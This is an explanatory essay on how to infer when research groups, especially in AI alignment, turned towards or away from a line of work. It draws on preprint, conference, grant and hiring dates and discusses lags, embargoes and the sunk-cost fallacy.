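# Dating research decisions from publications, grants and hiring

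## What a research decision is and why its traces appear late

Dating a research decision means working out when a laboratory, research group or funder turned towards or away from a line of work. Outsiders rarely see the decision itself, so they have to infer its date from papers, grant listings and job postings, which appear months or years later. Economists who study government spending and analysts of drug development face a similar problem. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, the problem arises when someone claims that a disappointing result led researchers to abandon a method, or that they carried on regardless. Either claim depends on when researchers turned away from the method, and dates inferred from public traces tend to be too late.

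In an invented example, a team of six at an AI company has spent two years on one technique for inspecting the inside of language models. In January two of them find that a much cheaper method works about as well, and they start to have doubts. In February a new hire begins another project with the old technique because the team had promised it to her in the autumn. In March the team lead and the research director decide that the team will move to other work. A paper on the old technique is nearly finished and nobody wants to waste it, so the team submits it to a conference in May and posts it in June as a preprint, a paper put online before or without peer review. The conference accepts it in September, and a team member presents it as a poster in December, nine months after the team gave up the technique.

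The calendar is realistic. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, set a full-paper deadline of 6 May 2026 and scheduled its acceptance decisions for 24 September and its meetings for 6 to 13 December.

Suppose an observer counts the team's conference papers on the technique each year. The team has one this December, as it did last December, and none the following December. The observer concludes that the team changed course some time after this December, which is at least nine months too late. If the observer dates the change by the first conference without a paper, the estimate is twenty-one months late. If the new hire's project also ends in a paper, the delay grows by another year.

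### Five dates that people run together

At least five dates could count as when this team dropped its old work. Suppose the team publishes a note about its new direction the following January, and its last contract for the old work ends that March.

| Date | Invented team | How an outsider can get at it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First doubts | January | Interviews and recollections |
| Last new project of the old kind | February | Preprint dates, minus the time a project takes |
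| Decision | March | An interval between the last evidence of commitment and the first evidence of a change |
| Announcement | The following January | The statement itself |
| End of spending | The following March | Grant end dates, contracts, accounts |

Methods for dating a change differ in which of these events they recover, and people who use them do not always notice. Subtracting a typical project's length from the dates of preprints gives the start of the last old project. Reconstructing a whole field's history from its papers similarly estimates how many projects began each month. Dating the decision from either estimate also requires an allowance for work that people start or finish after it. Job postings and team changes help narrow the interval around the decision. A grant's award date marks the funder's commitment, and its end date marks the end of spending. No calculation from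 public traces can date the first doubts.

The order in the table can also change. A large laboratory may start an old-style project after the decision, for instance because an intern has already accepted an offer to work on it.

OpenAI's exit from robotics is an unusually clear example of the gap between a decision and its announcement. Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, reported on 20 July that the company's cofounder Wojciech Zaremba had mentioned the end of the robotics team on a podcast. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, a spokesperson said that the company had made the decision "last October", nine months earlier. In between, the team kept publishing. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks and set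 a table. They gave a talk on the work at a NeurIPS workshop in December and posted the preprint in January with fifteen OpenAI authors, including Zaremba. A count of papers that winter would have suggested a healthy robotics group. Later coverage still gave inconsistent dates. IoT World Today's *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* puts the closure in 2021, the year it was announced, in its headline and in 2020, the year it was decided, a few lines further down.

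The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit then based in Berkeley, is a messier case. It began a set of research directions in 2017, and in December 2019 it said it was disappointed with their concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (21 December 2020), its executive director Nate Soares wrote that the main project had "largely failed". MIRI linked the change of course to working arrangements its staff adopted after the pandemic began in March, so the decision probably fell between spring and December 2020. It is hard to narrow the date further because, even at the announcement, some staff were still trying to rescue the old work while others were leaving.

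Neither budgets nor paper counts would have revealed MIRI's change of direction. MIRI expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million in 2020 and between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, so its forecast was consistent with no change in spending. It also kept most of its research private and warned that its public write-ups were unrepresentative, so a count of papers would have tracked other projects. MIRI then took much longer to find a replacement than to give up the old line of research. MIRI (2024) described 2021–2022 as a time of re-evaluating its strategy, and in a separate strategy post MIRI wrote of "several years of reorienting". An organization can therefore decide to leave one line of work years before it decides to adopt another.

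In *Opening up Decision Making*, the organisation theorists Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) take a decision to be a commitment to action, and argue that many commitments cannot be clearly dated. For example, a board minute may record the decision to build a factory when the owner had made up her mind six months earlier, on a visit to the site. They also retell a story about a car maker whose managers hired consultants to find out who in the company had decided to launch a major new model, though possibly nobody had. They conclude that a "decision" is sometimes just something observers read into an action.

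The date of a research decision can be a single day or a longer period during which those in charge decided to shift effort. If a team stops starting projects of a certain kind and nobody ever discusses it, the decision can't be dated even to a period, although the last new project can still be dated.

### Signals, lags and stocks

A *signal* is a public, datable trace of research effort, such as the June preprint. The January conversation between two doubtful researchers doesn't count as one. The *lag* is the time from a decision, or from the start of a project, to the signal it produces. A project that began in September and reached a preprint in June has a lag of nine months. Lags vary between projects, and the *lag distribution* of a group of projects is the share whose signal appears after one month, two months and so on, for example a tenth in the third month and a fifth in the sixth.

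When effort shifts, *leading signals* change before other signals, and *lagging signals* change after them. If the invented team rewrites its job postings in April, the postings lead and the conference count lags. A leading signal is early only relative to other signals, and will usually still come after the decision.

The *wind-down* is the period after a decision in which people finish and publish the projects already under way, as the invented team does from March to December. *Flow* is what people newly start in a period, and *stock* is everything active at one time. In April, the team's flow of new projects on the old technique is zero, but its stock is two: the nearly finished paper and the new hire's project. The wind-down happens because a decision can cut the flow at once, but the stock shrinks only as projects end. Since papers come from the stock, this delay is most of the reason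 traces appear late.

The recorded stock of active projects can also include dead ones. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed drug projects in mid-stage clinical trials and found some that developers had neither advanced nor officially stopped. Databases kept listing these "zombie" projects as active, and Krieger had to drop projects from the data after 32 quarters, or eight years, in the same stage.

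*Right truncation* is the undercount of recent activity whose signals have not yet appeared. In April, for example, nobody outside the company can count the new hire's project. *Deconvolution* means recovering the timing of hidden events from delayed signals and a known lag distribution. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate past infections from later diagnoses, and they call one form of it back-calculation.

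Subtracting the average lag from a preprint's date can give a start date that is wrong by more than a year, because lags vary between projects. Suppose a group starts ten projects in the same month. Five reach a preprint after three months, three after six, one after twelve and one after twenty-four, so the average lag is just under seven months. Subtracting that from the date of the last preprint puts the start about seventeen months too late, while subtracting it from the date of the first puts it about four months too early. An observer who measures the average after six months, when only eight preprints exist, gets about four months and will probably overestimate the group's speed.

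People often say that medical research takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on these delays and found that three sources reached that figure by measuring different stretches of the process, one of them by adding together studies of separate phases. Few papers reported how widely the lags varied. One review that Morris and colleagues cite found that clinical trials with negative or null results appeared just over a year later on average than those with positive results. But the negative trials took six to eight years to appear and the positive ones four to five, so the gap between two particular trials could be four years.

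Adding up typical lags for each stage does not work well either. In a study of AIDS trials from the same review, the median was 2.6 years from registration to completion, 1.4 from completion to submission and 0.8 from submission to publication. These add up to 4.8 years, but the median from registration to publication was 5.5. The figures don't apply to alignment, where a project may take months, but adding typical lags is unreliable there too.

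### One organisation and a whole field

An organisation's shift in research usually comes from one decision, even if that decision takes months. A field has nobody in charge, so its shift comes from many decisions that different groups make at different times, often for different reasons. A single date for the field's shift can only summarise those decisions, for example by giving the month by which half the groups had stopped starting projects of the old kind.

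This makes a decline hard to interpret. Papers on a technique might decrease gradually over two years because every group dropped it in the same month and then finished its projects at different speeds, or because the groups dropped it one after another and each published quickly. The totals can look identical, so telling the two cases apart requires either a good estimate of the distribution of lags or dates for individual groups.

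The COVID-19 pandemic caused a nearly simultaneous shift in research. Riccaboni and Verginer (2021), in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research*, compared life-science topics by how closely they related to the disease, and found that publications, grants and clinical trials moved suddenly towards the closely related ones. They could treat the outbreak as an external shock with a known start, but most fields change direction without such a shock.

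Drug development looks more like the ordinary case. Krieger measured how firms reacted when a competitor's drug failed. Firms ended their own projects at a 23 percent higher rate if the failed drug used the same biological mechanism, and at more than double the rate if it also treated the same disease. Few projects ended even then, because the average project had only a 1.2 percent chance of ending in any quarter. Doubling that rate would still leave about 98 projects in 100 running three months later. Alignment groups can probably move faster than firms in the middle of a clinical trial, so these percentages can't be used to predict how they would react. But there is probably still a gap between one group's reaction and its field's.

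### What depends on the date

Misdating a decision can lead an observer to mistake its cause. Suppose the invented team decides on its change in March, and another laboratory publishes a damaging result about the team's technique in July. An observer who dates the change after December will wrongly credit the July result. An observer can also make the opposite mistake and rule out a paper's influence because the decision came before it. Researchers often hear about results before publication, so the decision may still be a response to them.

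Sometimes the public dates don't show the order of events. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that sparse autoencoders (small networks that split a model's internal activity into separate, readable features) did worse than a simpler method on a test task. In the same post, they announced that they were deprioritising fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Readers know that the result contributed to the decision because the team said it did, along with "parallel work".

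The choice of date also affects how quickly researchers appear to respond to evidence. The invented team took two months, from January to March. If its decision were dated to the December conference, it would appear to have taken eleven, and someone might reasonably accuse it of withholding bad news for most of a year.

Economists have found that misdating a decision can change the sign of its estimated effect as well as the size. Governments announce spending, authorise it, sign contracts and only later pay. Studies that identified spending increases from recorded spending found that they raised household consumption, while studies that used the dates of the news found that they lowered it. Ramey (2011), in *Identifying Government Spending Shocks*, traced much of the conflict to timing. In simulations for a working-paper version, late dating could make consumption appear to rise in a model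 economy where it fell.

Briganti, Brunet and Sellemi (2026), in *Why Does GDP Move Before Government Spending?*, found that official US spending figures behave like a moving average of spending authorisations, delayed by three to four quarters. Estimates based on the official figures had each extra dollar of spending adding 50 to 80 cents to output, while estimates based on authorisations came to about a dollar or more. In annual data, the delay was severe enough that the official series no longer contained enough information to recover the original changes. A yearly count of conference papers may have the same problem, because it is both late and coarse. Preprints also appear late, but they are dated to the day.

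## Dating work from preprints, conference papers and journals

Papers are the most plentiful public record of alignment research, but a single paper can have four or five dates spread over more than a year. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) are three of the largest, and each has one deadline a year for full papers. An observer who knows their calendars can often work out when work was finished to within a few months, though it is much harder to find out when it began.

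### From first experiment to conference

Suppose the new hire in the invented team runs her first experiment on 16 February 2026 and finishes a full draft on 7 May, one day after the NeurIPS deadline. On 11 May she posts the draft on arXiv, the preprint server that most of the field uses. She submits it to ICLR on 25 September, ICLR accepts it on 16 December, and she presents it in 2027. The experiments and writing took less than twelve weeks, but an observer could date the work to May, September or December 2026, or to 2027.

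The review times below are based on the NeurIPS calendars and the 2026 and 2027 calendars of ICML and ICLR. Two dates come from unofficial AIScholar listings. *2026 The Fourteenth International Conference on Learning Representations* gives the start of ICLR 2026, and *ICML 2026* gives that conference's decision date. ICML's 2027 deadlines are provisional.

| Conference | Paper deadline | Decisions | Conference starts | Deadline to decision | Deadline to conference |
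| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR 2026 | 24 Sep 2025 | 22 Jan 2026 | 23 Apr 2026 | 120 days | 211 days |
| ICML 2026 | 28 Jan 2026 | 30 Apr 2026 | 6 Jul 2026 | 92 days | 159 days |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 Sep 2026 | 6 Dec 2026 | 141 days | 214 days |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 Sep 2026 | 16 Dec 2026 | 2027 | 82 days | – |
| ICML 2027 | 22 Jan 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 31 Jul 2027 | 101 days | 190 days |

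Reviewing takes 82 to 141 days, and successful authors then wait another 67 to 91 days to present. These lags change from year to year. ICLR cut its reviewing time by 38 days between 2026 and 2027, while ICML lengthened the time from deadline to conference by 31 days. Planned dates can also change. ICLR's 2027 author guidelines still list 16 September and 9 December, but its call for papers and home page list the later dates in the table.

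Workshops, the smaller meetings attached to each conference, are much faster. NeurIPS suggested 29 August 2026 as the submission date for workshop papers and required decisions by 29 September. For its 2027 workshops, ICLR suggests a submission date of 1 February and requires organisers to put accepted papers online by 26 February. A workshop paper can therefore be public within a month of submission. It also tends to show a project at an earlier stage, because it often describes unfinished work.

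### What a missed deadline costs

A team that just misses one conference's deadline can wait for the next of the three conferences. The table shows how much later that team submits and hears back than a team that met the first deadline.

| Missed deadline | Next deadline | Later submission | Later decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICML, 28 Jan 2026 | NeurIPS, 6 May 2026 | 98 days | 147 days |
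| NeurIPS, 6 May 2026 | ICLR, 25 Sep 2026 | 142 days | 83 days |
| ICLR, 25 Sep 2026 | ICML, 22 Jan 2027 | 119 days | 138 days |

Missing NeurIPS means the longest wait to submit but the shortest extra wait for a decision, because ICLR reviews faster.

A paper finished on a random day would wait about two months for the next deadline. The chance of finishing in a given gap between deadlines is proportional to the gap's length, and the average wait in that gap is half its length, so the overall average is (98² + 142² + 119²) / (2 × 359), or 61 days. A team that submits to only one of the conferences would wait six months on average. Researchers plan around deadlines and rush to meet them, so the real wait is probably shorter, and they use some of it for extra experiments.

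Rejection causes longer delays. Authors rejected by ICML on 30 April 2026 had six days to resubmit to NeurIPS. When NeurIPS rejected papers on 24 September, ICLR's abstract deadline had already passed on 18 September, and its paper deadline was 25 September. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) also forbids authors to submit a paper to another conference with proceedings while NeurIPS is still reviewing it. Authors who saw poor reviews in July could withdraw and submit to ICLR. Those who waited for the decision would probably have to submit to ICML in January 2027, get a decision in May and present at the end of July, almost fifteen months after they first submitted.

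*Position* (2025), which argues for a conference track devoted to refutations, describes a paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2024 and that later won a best-paper award at ICLR 2025. The rejected paper's senior author said that its key contributions had not changed significantly in between. Luck plays a large part in such delays. Lorig (2026), in *Publishing Without Journals*, cites two experiments in which NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. The results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been rerun. Two teams that finish equally good work on the same day can easily have their papers accepted a conference cycle apart.

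### Which date to record

The date of version 1 on arXiv is usually the best single date to use. It is exact to the day and stays on record when the authors upload revisions. Observers need to check that they have the first version, because a paper posted in June and revised after acceptance also has a version dated September or later.

A paper's submission on OpenReview, the website where conferences such as ICLR run their reviewing, is sometimes earlier than its preprint. ICLR doesn't let authors edit a paper between the deadline and the release of reviews, so the submitted file is a reliable record of what they had finished by the deadline. But almost everyone submits close to the deadline, including people who finished months before, so it gives only a latest possible date for the work. The deadline also puts a year's ICLR papers into one week of September, so monthly counts of submissions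 mostly reflect the conference's schedule.

Acceptance and proceedings dates are useful mainly because they let an observer work out the submission deadline. If NeurIPS accepts a paper in September 2026 and the authors first post it in October, the observer still knows that a complete version existed by the 6 May deadline. Authors can add results during review, which makes this inference a little risky. From 2026, ICML reduces that risk by publishing the originally submitted version of every accepted paper alongside the final one.

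A careful list needs two dates for each paper. The first is the date by which the authors had finished a complete version, taken as the earliest of the arXiv date and any known submission deadline. This date helps in estimating when the project started. The second is the date on which outsiders could first read the paper, which matters if someone claims that it changed other people's minds. In the October example, the two dates are almost five months apart.

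### When authors post preprints

Many authors post preprints well after they submit the paper to a conference. *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 10,297 submissions to ICLR from 2018 to 2022. Only 1,486 (14 percent) were on arXiv before the reviewers' deadline. That deadline falls after the submission deadline, so the figure includes papers posted shortly after submission.

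Other papers reach arXiv later or never. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) matched 14,012 of about 28,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, or about half, to an arXiv paper of any date. Combining the two studies gives only a rough estimate, because they cover different years and may match papers differently, but it suggests that fewer than a third of the ICLR papers that reach arXiv do so before the reviews are due.

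*What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) reports that arXiv postings increased as the ICLR deadline approached, and that many came between submission and notification. Some papers went up a year before the deadline, and others only after the decision. An author who waits for the decision posts three to five months after submission, which adds the whole reviewing period to the lag.

Subtracting a fixed number of weeks from each arXiv date therefore won't recover the submission date. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018) instead measured the number of days between each paper's arXiv date and the deadline of the conference that published it. Because exact notification dates weren't available for every conference, the study counted a paper as posted before acceptance only if it appeared within 28 days after the deadline. That cut-off is stricter than necessary for conferences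 that take three months or more to decide. An observer who has the conference calendars can use the actual notification dates.

Papers on arXiv are also a biased sample of the work. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* reports that ICLR accepted about 49 percent of the submissions that were on arXiv and 33 percent of the others, averaged over 2017 to 2020. Some of this gap presumably arises because authors wait for acceptance before they post. The same study found that papers posted earlier were more likely to be accepted, but Jung and colleagues found an acceptance rate about 6.4 percentage points higher for papers posted at or after submission than for those posted before. Elazar and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of early posting itself and found it small or statistically insignificant.

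Rejected papers missing from arXiv matter most when dating a decision, because a team that has given up on a technique has less reason to revise and post a rejected paper about it. If the team leaves the paper on OpenReview, an arXiv count will make its output on the technique appear to end earlier than it did.

### Conferences that show rejected papers

ICLR publishes every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones, and eventually adds the authors' names. NeurIPS and ICML publish accepted papers and let authors choose whether to make rejected ones public. At NeurIPS, authors have two weeks after the decision to opt in, and few do. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 5,275 accepted papers and only 251 rejected ones, although the conference considered more than 21,000 submissions.

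ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions in its retrospective on that year's reviewing. It accepted 5,355 and rejected 8,408, and authors withdrew 5,042. A list of accepted papers would have left out more than 13,000 submissions.

Lists of accepted papers can also mislead about who lost interest in a method. Suppose a damaging result makes reviewers sceptical of a method, but researchers keep working on it at the same rate. Fewer papers on it would be accepted, even though submissions hadn't fallen. At NeurIPS, an outsider would see only the drop in accepted papers and might conclude that researchers had lost interest. At ICLR, an outsider can check both numbers in the conference's records.

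The public could read and discuss submissions to ICLR 2027 from 5 November 2026, when reviews came out, but authors' names stay hidden until the decisions on 16 December unless a paper is withdrawn. Someone studying a whole field can therefore count papers on a topic in November, but studying one laboratory generally means waiting until the names appear.

Even ICLR's records are incomplete. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports a survey in which 28.4 percent of authors said they had refrained from submitting to fully open conferences. More than half of those said they feared that later reviewers would hold a public rejection against the paper. Others avoided open conferences when their papers felt unfinished. So ICLR may be missing the tentative or contested work that an observer would most like to see when a method is in trouble.

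Many papers that ICLR makes public are hard to find elsewhere. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked for 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 in Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers that includes arXiv. He found 77.1 percent. Most of the rest were rejected papers that their authors had never posted to arXiv.

Datasets also differ in how many submissions they count for the same conference. Huang counts 11,663 submissions to ICLR 2025, while Jung and colleagues count 8,629, probably because their dataset leaves out most withdrawn papers. Using the larger dataset for early years and the smaller one for later years could create a false drop of about a quarter.

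### Journals and older estimates of delay

Most published estimates of the time from preprint to publication are much longer than the delays at machine-learning conferences. In *Is preprint the future of science?*, Xie, Shen and Wang (2021) used a database of 2.8 million preprints from 1991 to 2020. Among those that later appeared in a journal or at a conference, the average delay was about 14 months. It was around 400 days for arXiv as a whole, 822 days for economics and about seven months for biology.

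These figures cover a mix of fields over thirty years, and half of the preprints were in physics and mathematics. A paper posted on the day of the NeurIPS 2026 deadline would reach the conference 214 days later if accepted, about half the average delay for arXiv preprints. The averages also leave out most of the preprints, because only 41 percent had been published.

The same study contains an example of right truncation. The medical preprint server medRxiv had opened in June 2019, and many slower papers were still under review when the researchers took their data in late 2020. They warned that their figure of 103 days to publication reflected the quick "survivors".

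Some papers also reach arXiv only after formal publication, about 4 percent of arXiv papers by Xie and colleagues' estimate. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) found that most computer science preprints preceded publication, and that the share was 16 percentage points higher for journal papers than for conference papers. It attributes the difference to journals taking longer, which gives authors more reason to claim priority early. Journal timing is also less predictable than conference timing because journals have no shared deadline or decision day. If a journal prints the date it received a manuscript, that date is far more useful than the publication date.

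### Papers that companies hold back

A company can delay a paper's release in ways that outsiders can't infer from conference dates. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal vetting and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If a team there finishes such a paper in January, outsiders may not see it until July. Its arXiv date will be accurate for when it was posted, but six months later than when the work was finished.

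The start of an embargo can look like a change of research direction. Suppose a laboratory finishes four papers a month and, from January, holds half of them for six months. Outsiders see two papers a month from January to June and four a month from July. The researchers all stayed on the topic throughout, but outsiders would naturally conclude that half of them left and then came back.

Google DeepMind's reported six-month delay covered only some of its papers, so it would be wrong to subtract six months from all of them, and there is no reason to assume that OpenAI or Anthropic uses the same period. A paper's content gives better evidence of when the work was done. If a paper appears in December and tests only models released before the previous spring, its main experiments may have ended long before publication. This is suggestive at best, because researchers also stick with old models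 for convenience or to compare results with earlier work.

Correcting publication dates doesn't help with papers that a company never releases. A company might publish less on a topic because it stopped the work, or because the work became valuable enough to keep private. Papers alone don't show whether the company was putting less effort into the topic or more.

### The series itself has changed

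Paper counts from 2026 are hard to compare with earlier ones. ICLR submissions rose by about two thirds, from 11,663 for 2025 to 19,525 for 2026. The programme chairs say much of machine learning's growth came before AI tools could do much of the research. They also say AI has made it far easier to produce something that looks like a paper, and that researchers feel pressure to use it to publish more.

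For 2027 they limited each author to 20 submissions, including at most one paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer, which in practice means a paper by newcomers. The first limit should barely affect the number of submissions, since fewer than 0.2 percent of authors exceeded 20 papers in 2026. The second could matter more, because about 20 percent of the 2026 submissions had no author on the final list of reviewers, and about 40 percent of those had authors with several such papers.

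Since 1 October 2026 arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month, a rule it announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Submissions still reached a record that October. The cap applies to whoever uploads a paper, so a team with four finished papers can have two members upload two each. A researcher who handles all of a group's uploads may have to hold a paper until the next month. The delay is probably small for most alignment groups, but it will be worst around conference deadlines, when many papers are ready at once.

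Growth on this scale makes raw counts hard to interpret. If a technique accounted for 100 ICLR submissions in both 2025 and 2026, its share would have fallen from 0.86 to 0.51 percent. This could mean that researchers moved to other subjects, or only that thousands of newcomers worked on other subjects. Following a fixed set of research groups through both years avoids most of this problem but misses groups that start later.

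AI tools probably also shorten the work before submission. In its 2027 call for papers, ICLR told experienced authors that they could "perhaps" now complete the kind of project they submitted five years ago in half the time. This was an aside by the organisers, not a measurement. Project length is hard to measure directly because papers record when they were finished but not when the work began. Fellowships with fixed start dates, first commits in public code and authors' recollections can give start dates for some projects, but those projects may be unusual, and a first commit can come weeks after the first experiment.

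If projects have become shorter, lags based on older projects will produce start dates that are too early. Suppose a typical project used to take eight months and now takes four. An observer who subtracts eight months from the date of a June 2026 preprint will estimate that the project started in October 2025, when February 2026 is more likely. Faster experiments don't shorten the time between the submission deadline and the decision, because reviewing has its own fixed schedule.

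Shorter projects can also hide a decline in the number of projects started. If researchers start ten projects every month and the usual length falls from eight months to four over a year, that year's papers come from sixteen months of starts, so 40 extra papers appear without anyone starting more work. Researchers could start a quarter fewer projects throughout those sixteen months and still publish ten papers a month.

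### Building a dated list

Before counting papers, the analyst should write down which ones qualify, including whether a paper must develop the technique or may merely use it, and which affiliations tie it to a given organisation. Critical papers need a separate label. Since 2026, NeurIPS has let authors submit work under the heading "Negative Results", and a burst of such papers about a technique might come from people who are about to stop working on it.

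The search should cover arXiv, OpenReview and the organisation's own website, since alignment teams publish some results only as blog posts. Versions of the same work then need merging, because a project can appear as a workshop paper, a preprint, a rejected ICLR submission and a NeurIPS paper, often under different titles. NeurIPS also has a Journal Track for papers that a journal has already published, so the same work can reappear a year or more later. Jung and colleagues required similar titles and more than half of the authors in common, while Huang matched on similar titles within two years. Either rule will miss a paper whose title changed completely, so the matches for a single organisation are worth checking by hand.

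The observer then records every date they can find for each merged entry. The first row below is the new hire's paper, and the second is an invented paper whose authors waited for acceptance before posting it.

| Paper | arXiv version 1 | Earliest known deadline | Decision | Finished by | Public since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New hire's paper | 11 May 2026 | 25 Sep 2026 (ICLR) | 16 Dec 2026 | 11 May 2026 | 11 May 2026 |
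| Posted after acceptance | 1 Oct 2026 | 6 May 2026 (NeurIPS) | 24 Sep 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 1 Oct 2026 |

These papers were finished less than a week apart, but their arXiv dates differ by almost five months.

The most recent months of the list will be incomplete because some authors post only after acceptance. At least the last five months need a warning, and the warning should cover a longer period if the organisation embargoes papers or if papers are likely to have been rejected before being accepted. The observer should save a dated copy of the list and repeat the search a few months later. If the second search adds six papers to a month that had ten, the first list lacked more than a third of that month's papers, and the newest months in the second list probably need a similar correction.

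## Allowing for projects that finish after the decision

A dated list will usually include papers that a team finished after deciding to drop the technique. When the invented team decides to move on in March, it still has two projects under way, the nearly finished paper and the new hire's. An observer who takes either paper as a sign that the team still believed in the technique will date the decision too late. How much earlier the observer should date it depends on which projects the team chooses to finish.

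### When finishing makes sense

A team should finish a project if V/m is greater than r, where V is the value of the finished paper, m is the months of work left and r is the value per month of the best alternative. The time and money already spent don't affect this choice, because they are gone whether the team finishes or not.

Suppose a paper on the technique was worth 10 units until a bad result halved its value to 5, and a new project on something else yields 1 unit per month. The team should finish a project with two months left, which yields 2.5 units per month, but drop one with eight months left, which yields about 0.6. The bad result lowered the break-even point from ten months of remaining work to five.

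A project's age doesn't affect whether it is worth finishing. The new hire's project is only a month old in March, but it is about two months from a full draft, so it is as worth finishing as a year-old project with two months left.

V should include only the value that finishing adds. If the team could post its partial results now as a short note worth 2 units, finishing adds 3, and the break-even point falls to three months. Teams also misjudge m. If a project with "two months left" still needs two months when those are up, the calculation gives the same result and the team continues. A project can run half a year past the decision this way, even though the team misjudged only the schedule.

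The *sunk-cost fallacy* is the mistake of counting past spending as a reason to continue. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that could spend $1 million on a plane invisible to radar, although a rival already sold a better one. When the money would finish a $10 million project that was 90 percent complete, 41 of 48 students chose to spend it. When the company had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 did. A wish to finish things may explain part of the gap, since only the first version described a nearly complete project.

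The fallacy is hard to detect from a publication list because the projects that have already taken the most work are often also the closest to completion. It is easier to detect in a project that has taken a lot of work and still needs much more. For example, the finishing rule doesn't explain why a team would spend another eight months on a two-year-old project whose value has halved.

### How long the old output lasts

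Suppose ten researchers each work alone on projects that take ten months, and one of them starts a project every month. When the bad result arrives, their projects have one, two, and so on up to ten months left. If the team follows the rule, it finishes the five projects with five months or less to go. It keeps publishing one paper a month for five months, then publishes none.

A team that finishes everything publishes one paper a month for ten months. Its last five papers take 40 months of work and are worth 25 units, while the same work on new projects would have yielded 40. For the first five months, outsiders can't tell these two teams apart, or tell either from a team that hasn't made a decision.

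Subtracting the full ten months from the date of the last paper gives the right decision date for the team that finishes everything. For the team that follows the rule, it gives a date five months too early, because the project behind its last paper began five months before the decision. An observer who doesn't know which projects a team would have dropped can only give a range, which here is five to ten months before the last paper.

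Published output rarely drops all at once, because projects differ in length and a bad result hurts some papers more than others. Waiting for acceptance before posting a preprint adds several months. A sharp drop in finished work may therefore look like a gradual decline in the public record.

### Other reasons to carry on

Some old work continues because the person doing it has different incentives from the team. A doctoral student may need one more chapter on the technique to complete a thesis, even if the supervisor has lost interest. A group may have promised a funder a dataset or a report, which under multi-year funding can be due well after the decision. Co-authors at another institution may want to continue, and a paper they lead will still list the laboratory that has moved on.

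A team may finish a software library because other people use it, even after research on the underlying method has lost its appeal. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools, after its interpretability team had deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Such a release shows that the team thought the tools were worth providing, but it is weak evidence that the team planned more research of the same kind.

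Changing field also takes time, which affects researchers on short contracts differently from those with permanent jobs. Suppose a researcher needs four months to learn a new area and produces nothing in that time. If she has a permanent job and will move eventually, she loses those four months whenever she moves, so the break-even point for finishing is still five months. If her contract ends in eight months, moving now leaves her four productive months, worth 4 units, while finishing an eight-month project would give her 5. The last papers on an abandoned technique may therefore come disproportionately from students and others on short contracts.

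### What researchers lose by moving

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how the impact of researchers' work changes when they shift direction. Their data covered 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and 1.8 million patents from 1980 to 2015. For each paper, they compared the journals in its reference list with those the author had cited over the previous three years. The resulting "pivot size" runs from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap). For patents, they compared technology classes.

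The papers with the smallest pivots received about 30 percent more citations than the average for their field and year, and those with the largest received about 55 percent fewer. Part of this gap exists because researchers who make large pivots differ from those who don't. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, a paper with a pivot size of 1 was 7.5 percentage points less likely than one with a pivot size of 0 to be among the most-cited 5 percent. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the difference shrank but was still large, at 4.1 points.

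Their study of retractions comes closest to the situation of a team facing a damaging result. It compared researchers who had cited a paper before its retraction, but hadn't written it, with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the pivot sizes of those who had cited the paper at least once rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group. Among those who had cited it more than once, pivot sizes rose by 0.037 and the chance of writing a highly cited paper fell by 0.7 percentage points. In a smaller study of 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited psychology findings that later failed to replicate, pivot sizes rose by only 0.014.

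These average movements are small on a scale from 0 to 1. They could mean that most researchers adjusted a little, or that a few changed a lot and the rest carried on. Either way, researchers did not leave the area en masse after a damaging result. But these researchers had only cited the discredited work, and a team whose main method has failed has more reason to move.

COVID-19 drew researchers to a new subject rather than driving them from an old one. The study found about 95,500 papers on the disease in 2020 alone, which means that many scientists could start and publish new work within a year. One author went from studying the geography of crime to modelling the epidemic, with a pivot size of 0.95. The penalty for larger pivots was less consistent among COVID-19 papers. Larger pivots went with lower impact, measured by the standing of the journals, in about 60 percent of fields for these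 papers, compared with about 90 percent for other papers that year.

The pandemic is much better evidence of how fast researchers can enter a subject than of how fast they leave one, because many who began studying COVID-19 also published papers on other subjects in 2020.

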